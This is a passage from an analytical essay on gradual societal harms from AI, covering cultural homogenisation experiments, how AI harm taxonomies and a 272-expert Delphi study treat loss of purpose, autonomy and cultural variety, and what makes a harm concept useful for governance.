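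Including concealment in the definition also produces odd results. Suppose AI systems replaced every musician in a country and the public hated it but could not stop it. This would not count as memetic capture, because everyone could see it happening, though it would surely be at least as bad as the same change in a country where nobody minded. It would be clearer to define capture by the displacement and its effects, and to treat concealment as a separate claim that might be true only in some cases.

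The claim that a technology has captured us needs evidence beyond a lack of complaints, because people also don't complain when nothing is wrong. If silence proved capture, our contentment with printed books would prove that printing had captured us.

Better evidence is possible because people's preferences don't all change at once. An investigator could look for it in several places:

- People whom the change has not reached, such as those who do not use AI, may still notice what the others have stopped noticing.
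- Surveys and diaries from before the change record what people then said they would hate to lose.
- A randomly chosen group could spend a month with human company or human-made music in place of the AI version, and then say which they prefer.
- Loneliness, poor sleep and suicide are bad for people whatever music they like.

None of this would be conclusive, since non-users may be old-fashioned and a month may be too short to acquire a taste. But if people who had tried both versions regularly preferred the human one, we could reasonably suspect that they had been content before because they didn't know what they were missing. Kulveit and colleagues similarly accept that culture largely determines what people want, but think we can still study how different kinds of culture affect human welfare.

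Such evidence would also help to distinguish capture from ordinary changes that older people dislike. If a grandfather complains about his granddaughter's slang, we learn that their standards differ, but not whose are better. If she and her friends invented the slang, copied it from one another and dropped the words that sounded silly, then people produced, selected and passed it on. If an assistant had suggested the same words to millions of teenagers, Sahoo's worry about displacement might apply.

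It can be very hard to tell which of these happened. *Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical work on language, claims to offer a way to separate changes due to machines from ordinary change, but Brinkmann and colleagues regard the general problem as unsolved. Tools have always shaped culture, so there is no untouched baseline to compare with. Their example is "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already agree with. Researchers first blamed algorithms and later found that users' own choices mattered too. A staggered launch would help, because if an assistant reached some towns a year before others, linguists could check whether the new words appeared in those towns first.

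To call a cultural change capture, researchers would have to show both that a machine caused it and that the culture had stopped serving people or responding to their preferences.

Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies with power over AI's role in culture, along with an index of human influence over culture. Sahoo acknowledges that an assembly might choose to embrace AI-made culture, and would respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it. That seems sensible, but if cultural decline can keep people from noticing it, nobody could be sure whether the assembly had chosen freely or had already lost the ability to object.

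### Experiments on homogenisation

Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what people write, make or think, is much easier to test. Researchers usually use software to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They can then calculate how alike the texts are.

In an influential early study, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers judged more creative, but the stories were more alike (recounted in Li, Hu and colleagues, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, 2026). Each writer had a reason to accept the help, but readers as a group got less variety.

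In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and then to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly gave some people in each country an autocomplete tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to suggest up to ten words at a time.

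The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without the tool and 0.54 with it, where higher scores mean more alike and 1 is the maximum. Texts also became more alike within each country. To find out which country's writing moved towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with the tool in one country with texts written unaided in the other. The tool moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing (0.22 standard deviations) more than it moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing (0.12), but both effects were small.

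They then trained a simple program to tell which country a text came from. It was right for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, which mentioned no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Guessing "India" every time would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI, so the program could barely tell which country those emails came from.

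Some of the losses were easy to see. Indians who wrote about Diwali without the tool described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used it tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The tool's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with the tool, but no Indian chose it without the tool. Five of the 36 people who used the tool chose Christmas, only a slightly larger share than the 3 of 24 who chose it without the tool.

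The direction of these results is more convincing than their exact size. Each text appears in dozens of comparisons, so the thousands of similarity scores are far from independent. Indian participants also let AI write more of their texts (53%, compared with 42% for Americans), which may explain part of the difference between the countries. Agarwal and colleagues say that this greater reliance is itself a cultural difference worth studying. They may be right, but the remedy could then have as much to do with how people use the tool as with the model.

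Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, found that the loss of variety depended on what people used AI for. Native and non-native English speakers wrote creative metaphors in three groups. One group worked without AI, one got AI suggestions for both the metaphor and a short explanation of it, and one got AI help only with the explanation. The scores below show how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on its topic, so a higher score means less variety.

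| How people wrote | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor and the explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Own metaphor, with AI help on the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that metaphors became clearly more alike when AI suggested them. When people had AI help but thought of their own metaphors, the metaphors were not detectably less varied than those written unaided. Variety did fall in this group when the researchers also counted the explanations. AI help seems to have made this group's wording more uniform while leaving their ideas as varied as before.

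Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when neither group used AI. The difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas, but the study was too imprecise to show that AI had reduced it. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Dong and Yakura also asked AI models to imitate every participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the most varied imitations, with about 75% of the variety of the unaided human metaphors. Newer models may do better. Making the models choose words more randomly increased variety somewhat, but at the highest setting about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish.

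Li and colleagues tested where in the writing process a person can restore variety. Working in chains, 333 people and a set of AI agents produced 427 stories. In each chain, one contributor planned the story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Readers rated stories from all-AI chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories varied less. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what was already in a story, while people more often cut or transformed it.

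The researchers then had people fill one role in a chain of AI agents. Human planners made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the added variety lasted through the AI's later work. Human revisers also increased variety, but their stories were rated less creative. Human writers and reviewers made much less difference. This fits Dong and Yakura's results fairly well, since in both studies more variety remained when people supplied the ideas.

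All these experiments used short tasks in English, and none followed a society over several years. Over a longer period, people might tire of the common style and avoid it, or learn it so well that they used it without the tool. The experiments show that AI can make texts more alike, but they don't show how much a whole culture would lose.

### Variety, dominance and control

People who complain that AI is flattening culture may mean that there is less variety overall, that one culture dominates others, or that a community has lost control of its own material, and each of these can happen without the others.

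If an AI assistant nudged every country's business letters towards a style that borrowed equally from all of them, the letters would become less varied, but no country's style would dominate. The loss of variety might not do much harm, since few people read business letters for their style. Variety matters more in science and art, where unusual ideas can lead to discoveries.

Dominance can grow while some measures of variety stay the same or rise. In Agarwal's experiment, autocomplete made Indian texts more American while increasing their range of words to near the American level. Indians could likewise replace their own festivals with a larger number of different Western ones.

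As an example of lost control, suppose a company trained a music model on a community's sacred songs without permission and sold thousands of new versions. There would be more songs than before, and outsiders might come to admire the community's music. But its members would have lost the right to decide who sings the songs and when, and those who believe that only initiated people should hear them would have been seriously wronged. Sahoo proposes letting communities exclude their cultural material from AI training and use, or set conditions on it. This goes beyond individual consent, because a single member could not give permission for everyone else.

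A remedy for one of these harms can make another worse. The obvious way to make a model less Western is to train it on more material from other cultures, but some communities may want to withhold that material. Sahoo's proposals include both this right to refuse and mandatory corrections for training data that lacks diversity. A regulator might therefore find that a model represents a community badly because the community refused to share its material, and its members may accept the poor representation as a result of that choice.

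Too much diversity can also harm a culture. Brinkmann and colleagues worry about a "Tower of Babel", in which personalised assistants confirm each user's view of the world until people have too little in common to talk to one another. They leave open how much diversity a healthy culture needs.

### The country and its assistant

In the invented country, people's writing has become more alike, which is a clear case of homogenisation. Whether their ideas have also become more alike depends on how they use the assistant. The man who writes to the tax office has his own complaint and needs the assistant only for the wording. The father of the bride let the assistant think of his jokes, and if other fathers did the same, wedding guests may have started to recognise the jokes. An investigator could check this by comparing the jokes in speeches from before and after the assistant arrived, ignoring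 the phrasing.

The case so far does not show one culture dominating another. It would if, for example, the assistant kept replacing one region's formal way of addressing the elderly with the capital's more casual style. If the developer had trained the assistant on recordings of the closed choir without asking, the singers could complain that they had lost control of their songs, even if nobody's writing had changed.

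The country shows some signs of what Sahoo describes. AI writes many of the letters, and some people talk to the assistant when they might once have talked to friends at a club. But nobody has shown that the culture as a whole has stopped serving people, and 4 million adults who do not use the assistant every day are well placed to notice what has changed. There may be fewer such adults in a few decades. By then, a child who has only heard the assistant's version of a local song may prefer it to her great-grandmother's, though she could listen to both if someone has kept a recording of her great-grandmother singing.

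## Which harms do expert lists and public debate put first?

Governments, companies and campaigners often decide what to record and what to prevent by using taxonomies, which are lists that sort harms or risks into defined categories. A harm without a category is easy to overlook. For example, officials could not count what happened to the conductor who lost her choir until someone had decided which category it belonged in.

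### Where the lists put purpose, autonomy and variety

The MIT AI Risk Repository is one of the most widely cited lists. Slattery and colleagues built it by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions.

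This list partly covers all three losses. Under human–computer interaction, "loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand key decisions to AI. Its definition also mentions "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory", which is close to losing one's purpose. The loss of cultural variety falls under socioeconomic harm, in the subdomain "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". That subdomain also includes the disruption of creative industries, though either harm could happen without the other. For example, AI might put most musicians out of work and still produce more varied music than they did.

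*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the large-scale risks discussed in 86 documents, chosen from 1,781 search results, into 13 categories. It puts cultural changes under "irreversible change", so a loss of variety that people could easily reverse has no obvious place. No category is specifically about purpose or personal autonomy. The "control" category is about AI acting against human interests, which does not describe someone who can no longer choose a job unaided. AI that makes important personal decisions appears only among 50 sources of risk, as a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself.

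The search behind this taxonomy may explain part of the gap. It used phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "systemic harm" and "societal impact", so it could easily have missed a philosopher who wrote about AI and the point of work without using any of them.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lists 69 specific harms under nine types for AIAAIC, an incident repository. Autonomy is one of the nine types, but three of its four specific harms are identity theft, loss of copyright and loss of control over the commercial use of one's name or likeness. The taxonomy covers culture more fully. "Cultural dispossession" includes the erasure of a community's ways of speaking and joking, and other entries mention homogenised cultures and the decline of creativity and critical thinking. No entry covers purpose,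 and the nearest is probably "livelihood loss", which is mainly about being able to support oneself.

Abercrombie and colleagues also compared their list with eight others. Of the nine lists, seven include physical harm and only four include autonomy. Seven include "societal and cultural" harm, but this type also covers job losses, damage to public health and armed conflict, so a list can be counted here without mentioning culture.

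*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides harms into tangible ones, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible ones, which nobody can observe directly. A broken arm is tangible, and a child's distress at a violent video is intangible even if the child cries. This resembles Swierstra's division between hard and soft impacts, but it depends only on whether people can observe the harm. CSET's scheme classes racial discrimination as intangible, though few people would dispute that it is bad.

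In their CSET framework, Hoffmann and Frase suggest five categories of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment, and violations of rights, democratic norms and privacy. Harm to purpose, autonomy or cultural variety would have to go under "Other" unless a user of the framework added a category for it. It would also count as an AI harm only if it would not have happened without the AI's behaviour.

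CSET had practical reasons to be cautious about intangible harms. Its annotators disagreed about these more often than about tangible ones. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. When CSET applied its framework to the AI Incident Database, it kept only three intangible categories, partly because they were relatively easy to judge, but it counted any physical injury, even scraped skin.

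The International AI Safety Report 2026 groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Human autonomy has its own heading among the systemic risks, alongside effects on jobs, but purpose and cultural variety do not.

| List | Loss of purpose | Loss of autonomy | Loss of cultural variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Touched on under loss of agency | Own subdomain | Part of devaluation of human effort |
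| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | No category | No category, though AI that makes personal decisions is a source of risk | Irreversible change, if it lasts |
| AIAAIC | No category | Own type of harm | Cultural dispossession and related entries |
| CSET | Other | Other | Other |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No heading | Own heading | No heading |

Autonomy is the most prominent, perhaps because it is close to rights that lawyers already recognise. Purpose, the subject of Ziesche and Yampolskiy's ikigai risk, is the least prominent. The people who wrote the lists may have thought it unimportant, or they may have had few documents or incidents about it to work from.

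### How 272 experts ranked the risks

A harm can appear in a taxonomy without being a priority. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* lists its categories alphabetically, without assessing how plausible each one is. To get a ranking, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

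For each of the 24 risk subdomains in the MIT repository, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. An expert who gave 10 points to negligible harm (level 1), 20 to minor (2), 40 to substantial (3), 20 to severe (4) and 10 to catastrophic (5) would be giving that risk an average severity of 3. Substantial harm could mean between 1 and 99 deaths, while catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion or something comparably bad. That threshold is much lower than the 800 million people affected in Grey and Segerie's definition of catastrophe.

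The experts did this once assuming that nobody would take new precautions specific to AI, and once assuming that governments and organisations would take cost-effective ones. The five most severe risks without new precautions were these.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
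| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

The order within this table means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. The probabilities also need caution. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but many of them volunteered for the study, each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the percentages, though they share some of these weaknesses.

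Loss of human agency and devaluation of human effort both ranked outside the top five. Neither was among the five risks that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe even with precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, ranked 20th of 24. The welfare of AI systems also received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their charts because the scale did not cover harm to AI systems.

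Overreliance ranked much higher, at eighth, on a simpler question that asked all the experts to choose, from the full list of 24, up to three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and then the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). The experts were far from unanimous, since even the top risk received only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three at random.

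Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem more vivid, or that experts worry about things the severity scale does not fully capture. The two rankings came from partly different people, so the results cannot show which is right. But the scale itself gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously.

### What the rating scale could not record

The scale describes each level of severity for ten kinds of harm. Five are physical injury, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. The other five are toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to rights, democratic norms and privacy. These closely match the categories Hoffmann and Frase suggested in 2023, and Saeri and colleagues say they adapted the scale partly from CSET's framework. The experts therefore judged loss of agency, a risk on MIT's list, using a scale based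 partly on a framework that has no category for it.

Some experts' written comments show the difficulty. One expert rated loss of agency partly by financial losses of more than $10,000. Another pointed to suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support, and added that workers who lose their sense of purpose might harm themselves or others. On this reasoning, lost purpose matters as a possible cause of injury, so living another forty years without purpose would count for little as a harm. A third expert, asked about the devaluation of human effort, counted deaths in crashes involving self-driving features, because these features devalue the driver's attention. The comments are a selection, so they do not show how many experts reasoned like this.

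Financial loss is easier to record, but it can also be misleading. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. This counts as a catastrophe on the scale, even if everyone else became richer and the engineers soon found jobs they preferred. If they kept their salaries but came to see their work as pointless, the scale would show no financial loss.

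The five-year horizon also puts slow harms at a disadvantage. A cyberattack can do all its damage in a week, but it might take a generation to find out whether children who grew up with AI assistants can make their own decisions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine security disasters on their scale than gradual social changes.

Even on a better scale, lost purpose or variety might not rank at the top. Most people would rather live in a country with duller writing than in one where a million people had been killed, and many of the experts presumably would too. The study provides good evidence that AI specialists are very worried about weapons and concentrated power, but much weaker evidence that they consider losses of meaning and culture unimportant, because it gave them no scale for rating those losses directly.

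### How news coverage shapes the lists

News reports influence these lists too. CSET's staff came across the intangible harms they suggested while classifying incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to Hoffmann and Frase, more than 99% of the reports in that database were in English, and it probably overrepresents harms that make news. AIAAIC's taxonomy draws on a larger collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues from media, research and legal reports around the world.

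Researchers can hardly classify an incident that nobody has reported. Under AIAAIC's classification rules, a harm counts as "actual" only if articles or other public sources state that it happened, and as "potential" if they suggest that it reasonably might.

The OECD's monitor has the same limitation. Its figures and the Delphi rankings also measure different things, because the monitor counts past news reports while the experts estimated what might happen by 2030. A harm that produces many small incidents, such as fraud, could account for a large share of the news reports and still fall below a kind of weapon that nobody has yet used in the experts' rankings.

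When news counts and expert rankings agree, they are not fully independent evidence. Experts read the news, and the Delphi scale derives partly from categories that CSET found useful for classifying news reports. If both put lost purpose near the bottom, journalists' sense of what is newsworthy may have affected both results.

### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Many critics of AI companies think the most dramatic risks receive too much attention. They argue that time spent on hypothetical extinction is taken from people AI is already harming, for instance through wrongful arrests or biased loan decisions. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna titled a 2024 essay *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. Abercrombie and colleagues cite it when they say that researchers have spent much less time on near-term harms than others have spent on AI's benefits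 and risks.

People with very different interests have made this argument. Swoboda and colleagues list among them Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Gebru was concerned about people whom AI systems already harm, whereas Clegg's company had an obvious interest in playing down fears about its products. The argument may still be right, but this range of supporters shows that people can dismiss talk of extinction without committing themselves to doing more about present harms.

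In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, emphasised its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

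This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it all at the most frightening story. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of alarming coverage, because participants only read a few headlines in a survey. It also provides little evidence about weaker concerns, such as a vague feeling that everyone's emails sound the same. These might be easier to displace than concerns about the immediate harms Hoes and Gilardi studied, such as biased AI systems, which already have campaigners and news coverage.

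We can infer even less about legislatures from these results. A person can worry about extinction and biased algorithms at the same time, but a committee can't use the same meeting time to discuss both. Committees also have few expert staff, and lobbyists, party leaders and recent disasters affect what they discuss. The experts' top-three question is slightly closer to a legislator's problem, because experts could choose no more than three risks.

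But concern about extinction could also lead legislators to spend more time on AI. Suppose a committee holds four days of hearings on AI each year, all on present harms. After a frightening report, it holds ten days, five of them on catastrophe. The share of hearings on present harms has fallen from 100% to 50%, but they now get five days instead of four. A critic who looked only at the shares would conclude that catastrophe had distracted the committee from present harms, even though the extra day might let another witness testify about them.

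To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to examine hearings, bills, budgets and staff time before and after a surge of interest in extinction. They would also need a comparison case, perhaps a similar legislature where the surge came later. And they would need to count attention to loss of purpose and loss of cultural variety separately, because the total for "present harms" could rise while these two stayed at zero.

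### Where the closed choirs would go

The MIT repository has a category for each of the three changes in the invented country. People's writing becoming more alike belongs under devaluation of human effort, and lost confidence in one's own judgement belongs under loss of agency. The decline of clubs belongs under overreliance, because that category's definition mentions weaker social ties. An official who used CSET's framework without adding to it would have to put all three under "Other", and might exclude the decline of clubs entirely because the members chose to leave.

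The case would probably rank at level 1 on the Delphi scale, negligible harm, the same level as a brief failure of the traffic lights. Nobody has died, and the case mentions no property damage or rights violations. But if the closed choirs had lost a combined total of more than $10,000 in membership fees, the case would rise to level 2.

The experts also rated how vulnerable different sectors of the economy were. They considered the information sector, which includes publishing and film, highly vulnerable, but gave lower ratings to arts and entertainment, so culture ended up at both ends of the ranking. Choirs and other clubs might not count as culture at all, because the study groups civic and social organisations with hotels, restaurants and hair salons. The experts considered that sector one of the least vulnerable. One expert objected that civic and religious groups made it highly vulnerable,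 because disinformation campaigns might cost these groups their funding or provoke violence against them. But a choir's singers can also stop coming without any disinformation.

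## What must a harm concept do to be useful for governance?

An official who found closed choirs on a list of harms would still need to know which closures count, how many would justify action, and whom to ask for an explanation. Some harm concepts help answer such questions, and those that don't may be worth having for other reasons. Research on social science, law and the phrase "AI safety" helps to tell the two kinds apart.

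### What makes a concept good?

Political scientists have attached at least 35 different attributes to the word "ideology", so two of them can argue about it without discussing the same thing. In *What Makes a Concept Good?*, Gerring (1999) agrees with the usual advice to define one's terms but thinks it is insufficient, because a writer still has to choose between definitions. A definition can pick out nearly all the right cases and still be a poor one. For example, "featherless animal that walks on two legs" describes humans, but it is not what anyone means by "human".

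Gerring proposes eight criteria:

- Familiarity is how well the term and its definition fit what people already mean.
- Resonance is how readily the term sticks in the mind.
- Parsimony is how short the term and its list of defining attributes are.
- Coherence is how well the attributes and cases belong together.
- Differentiation is how clearly the concept stands apart from its neighbours, and how easily researchers can apply it to what they observe.
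- Depth is how much else the cases have in common, beyond the definition.
- Theoretical utility is how much the concept helps researchers to draw wider conclusions.
- Field utility is how useful the concept is alongside related concepts and cases.

These criteria often conflict, and Gerring describes choosing a concept as a tug of war that may have several acceptable results. For example, a writer who wants a catchy label may invent a word, but invented words are the least familiar. Gerring also thinks researchers can't avoid these conflicts by limiting themselves to things they can count, such as deaths and votes, because they would then have very little important to say.

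### What a legal definition needs

Poor concepts can do more damage in law than in scholarship, because a legislature that adopts one may punish the wrong people rather than just confuse readers. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) therefore derives his requirements for legal definitions mostly from principles that bind lawmakers in the European Union and the United States.

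The EU's principle of proportionality forbids rules that go further than their objective requires, so a definition must not include cases that don't need regulating. It must also cover every case that does, or the rules won't be effective. The EU's principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine both require that people can tell what the law demands of them, so a definition must be precise and, at least in principle, understandable to people without expert knowledge. As a matter of good legislative practice, officials should also be able to apply it easily, using information they normally have, and it should be flexible enough to still work as technology advances.

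Schuett finds that definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail the most important of these requirements. If a law defines AI as systems that achieve goals in the world, it covers a harmless program that plays games. But it may leave out a driverless car that can't recognise pedestrians, since the car doesn't achieve its goals. He recommends that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and define its main causes, which may be how a system works, what people use it for, or what it can do. A law might then apply to police use of facial recognition systems that learned from labelled examples.

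One objection is that courts cope with vague words all the time. Schuett replies that some words are much vaguer than others, and that leaving a word to the courts only changes who has to define it. He accepts that lawyers in common law countries, where judges develop many definitions, may mind this less than he does.

His examples are mostly words for technologies, which people can define without judging the technology. A word for a harm includes a judgement. Two lawmakers can agree on what facial recognition is and still disagree about whether to ban it, but if they agree that something is cultural harm, they have already agreed that it is bad.

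### Redesigning the concept of AI safety

In philosophy, "conceptual engineering" means assessing and improving concepts, as opposed to describing how people already use them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, begin by asking what a concept of AI safety is for. They answer that it should explain what typical research in the field has in common and help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

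They conclude that AI safety is best understood as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They reject narrower definitions that cover only future catastrophes, or only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. One reason they give is that a language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from the text in its training data, so a field that studied only bomb-making instructions would miss the connection.

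Many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these researchers often don't follow it in practice, and treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. This matters because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and which experts politicians consult.

Their definition depends heavily on the word "harm", which they leave undefined. Their practical argument is also weaker than it looks. They compare a research community that supports projects purely according to how much harm each will prevent with communities that favour work on catastrophes or engineering. The first would do better, but nobody can judge projects that accurately in advance, and adopting a broad concept would not change that. A narrow concept might sometimes protect an unfashionable subject from more popular ones. Even so, asking what a concept is for before deciding what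 it should mean seems right for harm concepts too.

### Seven tests

These works suggest seven tests for a harm concept that a government or company is supposed to act on. This reference combines the tests, which none of the works proposes as a set.

- Boundary: people can tell what the concept excludes. Gerring supports this with differentiation, and Schuett with his warnings against definitions that cover too much or too little.
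- Severity threshold: people can tell how bad an effect must be before somebody has to act. Schuett does not ask for a threshold by name, but proportionality is a good reason to have one.
- Agreement: enough people accept that the outcome is bad. This is one of Swierstra's conditions for a hard impact, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that AI safety research largely takes it for granted.
- Causal link: an investigator can connect the outcome to something that a particular person or organisation did. This too comes mainly from Swierstra. Schuett's advice to define the causes of a risk comes close, but his causes are features of systems, and he leaves the question of whom to regulate to other work.
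- Indicators: somebody can observe evidence that the concept applies. Gerring asks whether researchers can put a concept into operation, and Schuett whether officials can apply it with the information they have.
- Duty: something follows that a particular person or organisation must do. Legal certainty requires that people know their obligations, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept that leads to less harm.
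- Stable meaning: the word means much the same to different communities, and continues to do so. Gerring's familiarity and Schuett's understandability and flexibility all support this.

A concept that does better on one test may do worse on another. The best-known conflict is between precision and adaptability. Suppose a law bans chatbots that flatter their users in writing. Such a law would be easy to apply, but a developer could avoid it by giving the chatbot a voice. A law against any software that affects people's moods would cover the voice chatbot, but it would also cover software that chooses songs for a radio station. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by putting the details in a separate list that is easier to amend. Schuett points out that the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act relied far more on lists of techniques and uses than on its definition of AI.

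A threshold can conflict with the aim of covering everything that matters. A law that recognised only losses above $10,000 per person would exclude many trivial complaints, but also every singer in the invented country, however many choirs closed. Indicators can narrow a concept more than anyone intended. An employer whose staff must pass a yearly arithmetic test may drill them in arithmetic and let their other skills decline. And if officials wait for general agreement that an outcome is bad, it may be hard to reverse by then.

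### Different purposes need different tests

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on what people want to use the concept for.

| Purpose | What the concept needs most | What can wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing attention | Some agreement that the outcome is bad, and a term people remember | Threshold, causal link and duty |
| Guiding research | Boundary, indicators and stable meaning | Agreement and duty |
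| Setting a duty to report | Boundary, threshold, indicators and someone who must report | Proof that AI caused the outcome |
| Imposing liability | All seven | Nothing |

In the invented country, a journalist could write that the towns are going quiet, and readers would understand her without knowing how many clubs had closed. A sociologist would need more precision, because she would have to decide whether two choirs that merged count as one closure. A regulator could require the developer to disclose each year how many people talk to the assistant for more than four hours a day, without first proving that these people had left their clubs because of it. But if a singer sued the developer for the loss of his choir, a court would need proof that the assistant caused the loss, and would have to decide what the choir was worth to him.

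A law also needs different evidence to prevent harm than to compensate for it. In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu contrast the EU's AI Act, which bases safety requirements on risk, with a Canadian bill, never enacted, that classified systems by the harm they could do. They favour more attention to risk so that regulators can act before anyone is hurt. A preventive rule needs evidence that an outcome is likely enough to justify the cost of preventing it. Compensation requires evidence that the outcome happened to somebody, so a harm concept can be good enough for one purpose and not the other.

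A term can also draw attention because its vagueness lets each reader supply a different fear. A legislature that later adopts the term will have to decide which of those fears it covers.

### Deskilling

Deskilling does fairly well on these tests once somebody names the ability. The concept covers only losses caused by relying on a machine, so it excludes skills that people lose through illness or age. It also excludes novices who never acquired the skill, so a rule to protect them would have to mention them separately. But the definition doesn't specify which abilities matter, and few people would want a law to preserve skill at using printed logarithm tables.

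The concept has no threshold either, though a profession could set one. Suppose a hospital's doctors, like those at the Polish clinics, find growths in fewer of their unaided colonoscopies after getting used to AI. The hospital might decide that a fall of five percentage points calls for retraining. Most patients would probably agree that such a loss is bad, because they want a doctor who can manage when the software fails. People would agree much less about whether a decline in handwriting is bad.

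Linking the loss of skill to an actor is possible but difficult. A hospital decides whether to buy the software and how much unaided practice its doctors get, while the doctors partly decide how much to rely on it. A good trial can show that a tool weakens skill on average, but it can't easily show that the tool weakened a particular doctor's skill. Evidence about averages may be enough for a rule on training, though probably not for a lawsuit.

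Deskilling does best on indicators, since an examiner can test what people do without the tool. The duties are also fairly obvious at work and in school, where employers can schedule regular practice without AI and schools can hold some exams without it. Elsewhere, it is harder to say who should do anything. If a retired man forgets how to write a formal letter, the developer can reasonably answer that it gave him the help he asked for.

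"Deskilling" has a reasonably stable meaning, though sociologists also use the word for jobs that come to require less skill. A machinist may keep all his ability in a job that no longer uses it, so a law would have to specify whether it protects the worker's ability or the content of the job.

### Ikigai risk

The boundary of ikigai risk is unclear because *ikigai* can mean either a feeling of purpose or the activities that produce it. A portrait painter who loses her clients to AI may still feel that life is worth living because of her grandchildren, so she has lost an ikigai in the sense of an activity but not in the sense of a feeling. Ziesche and Yampolskiy write of people who can "no longer" pursue their ikigai. This sounds like a strict threshold, but it is not clear whether it covers a painter who can still paint at weekends, or one who gives up for a year and then starts again.

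The concept attracts surprisingly wide agreement. Nearly everyone would accept that a life without any sense of purpose is bad for the person living it, and probably more people would accept this than would mind losing their ability to do mental arithmetic. People start to disagree when someone has to decide which purposes deserve protection and who should bear the burden of protecting them.

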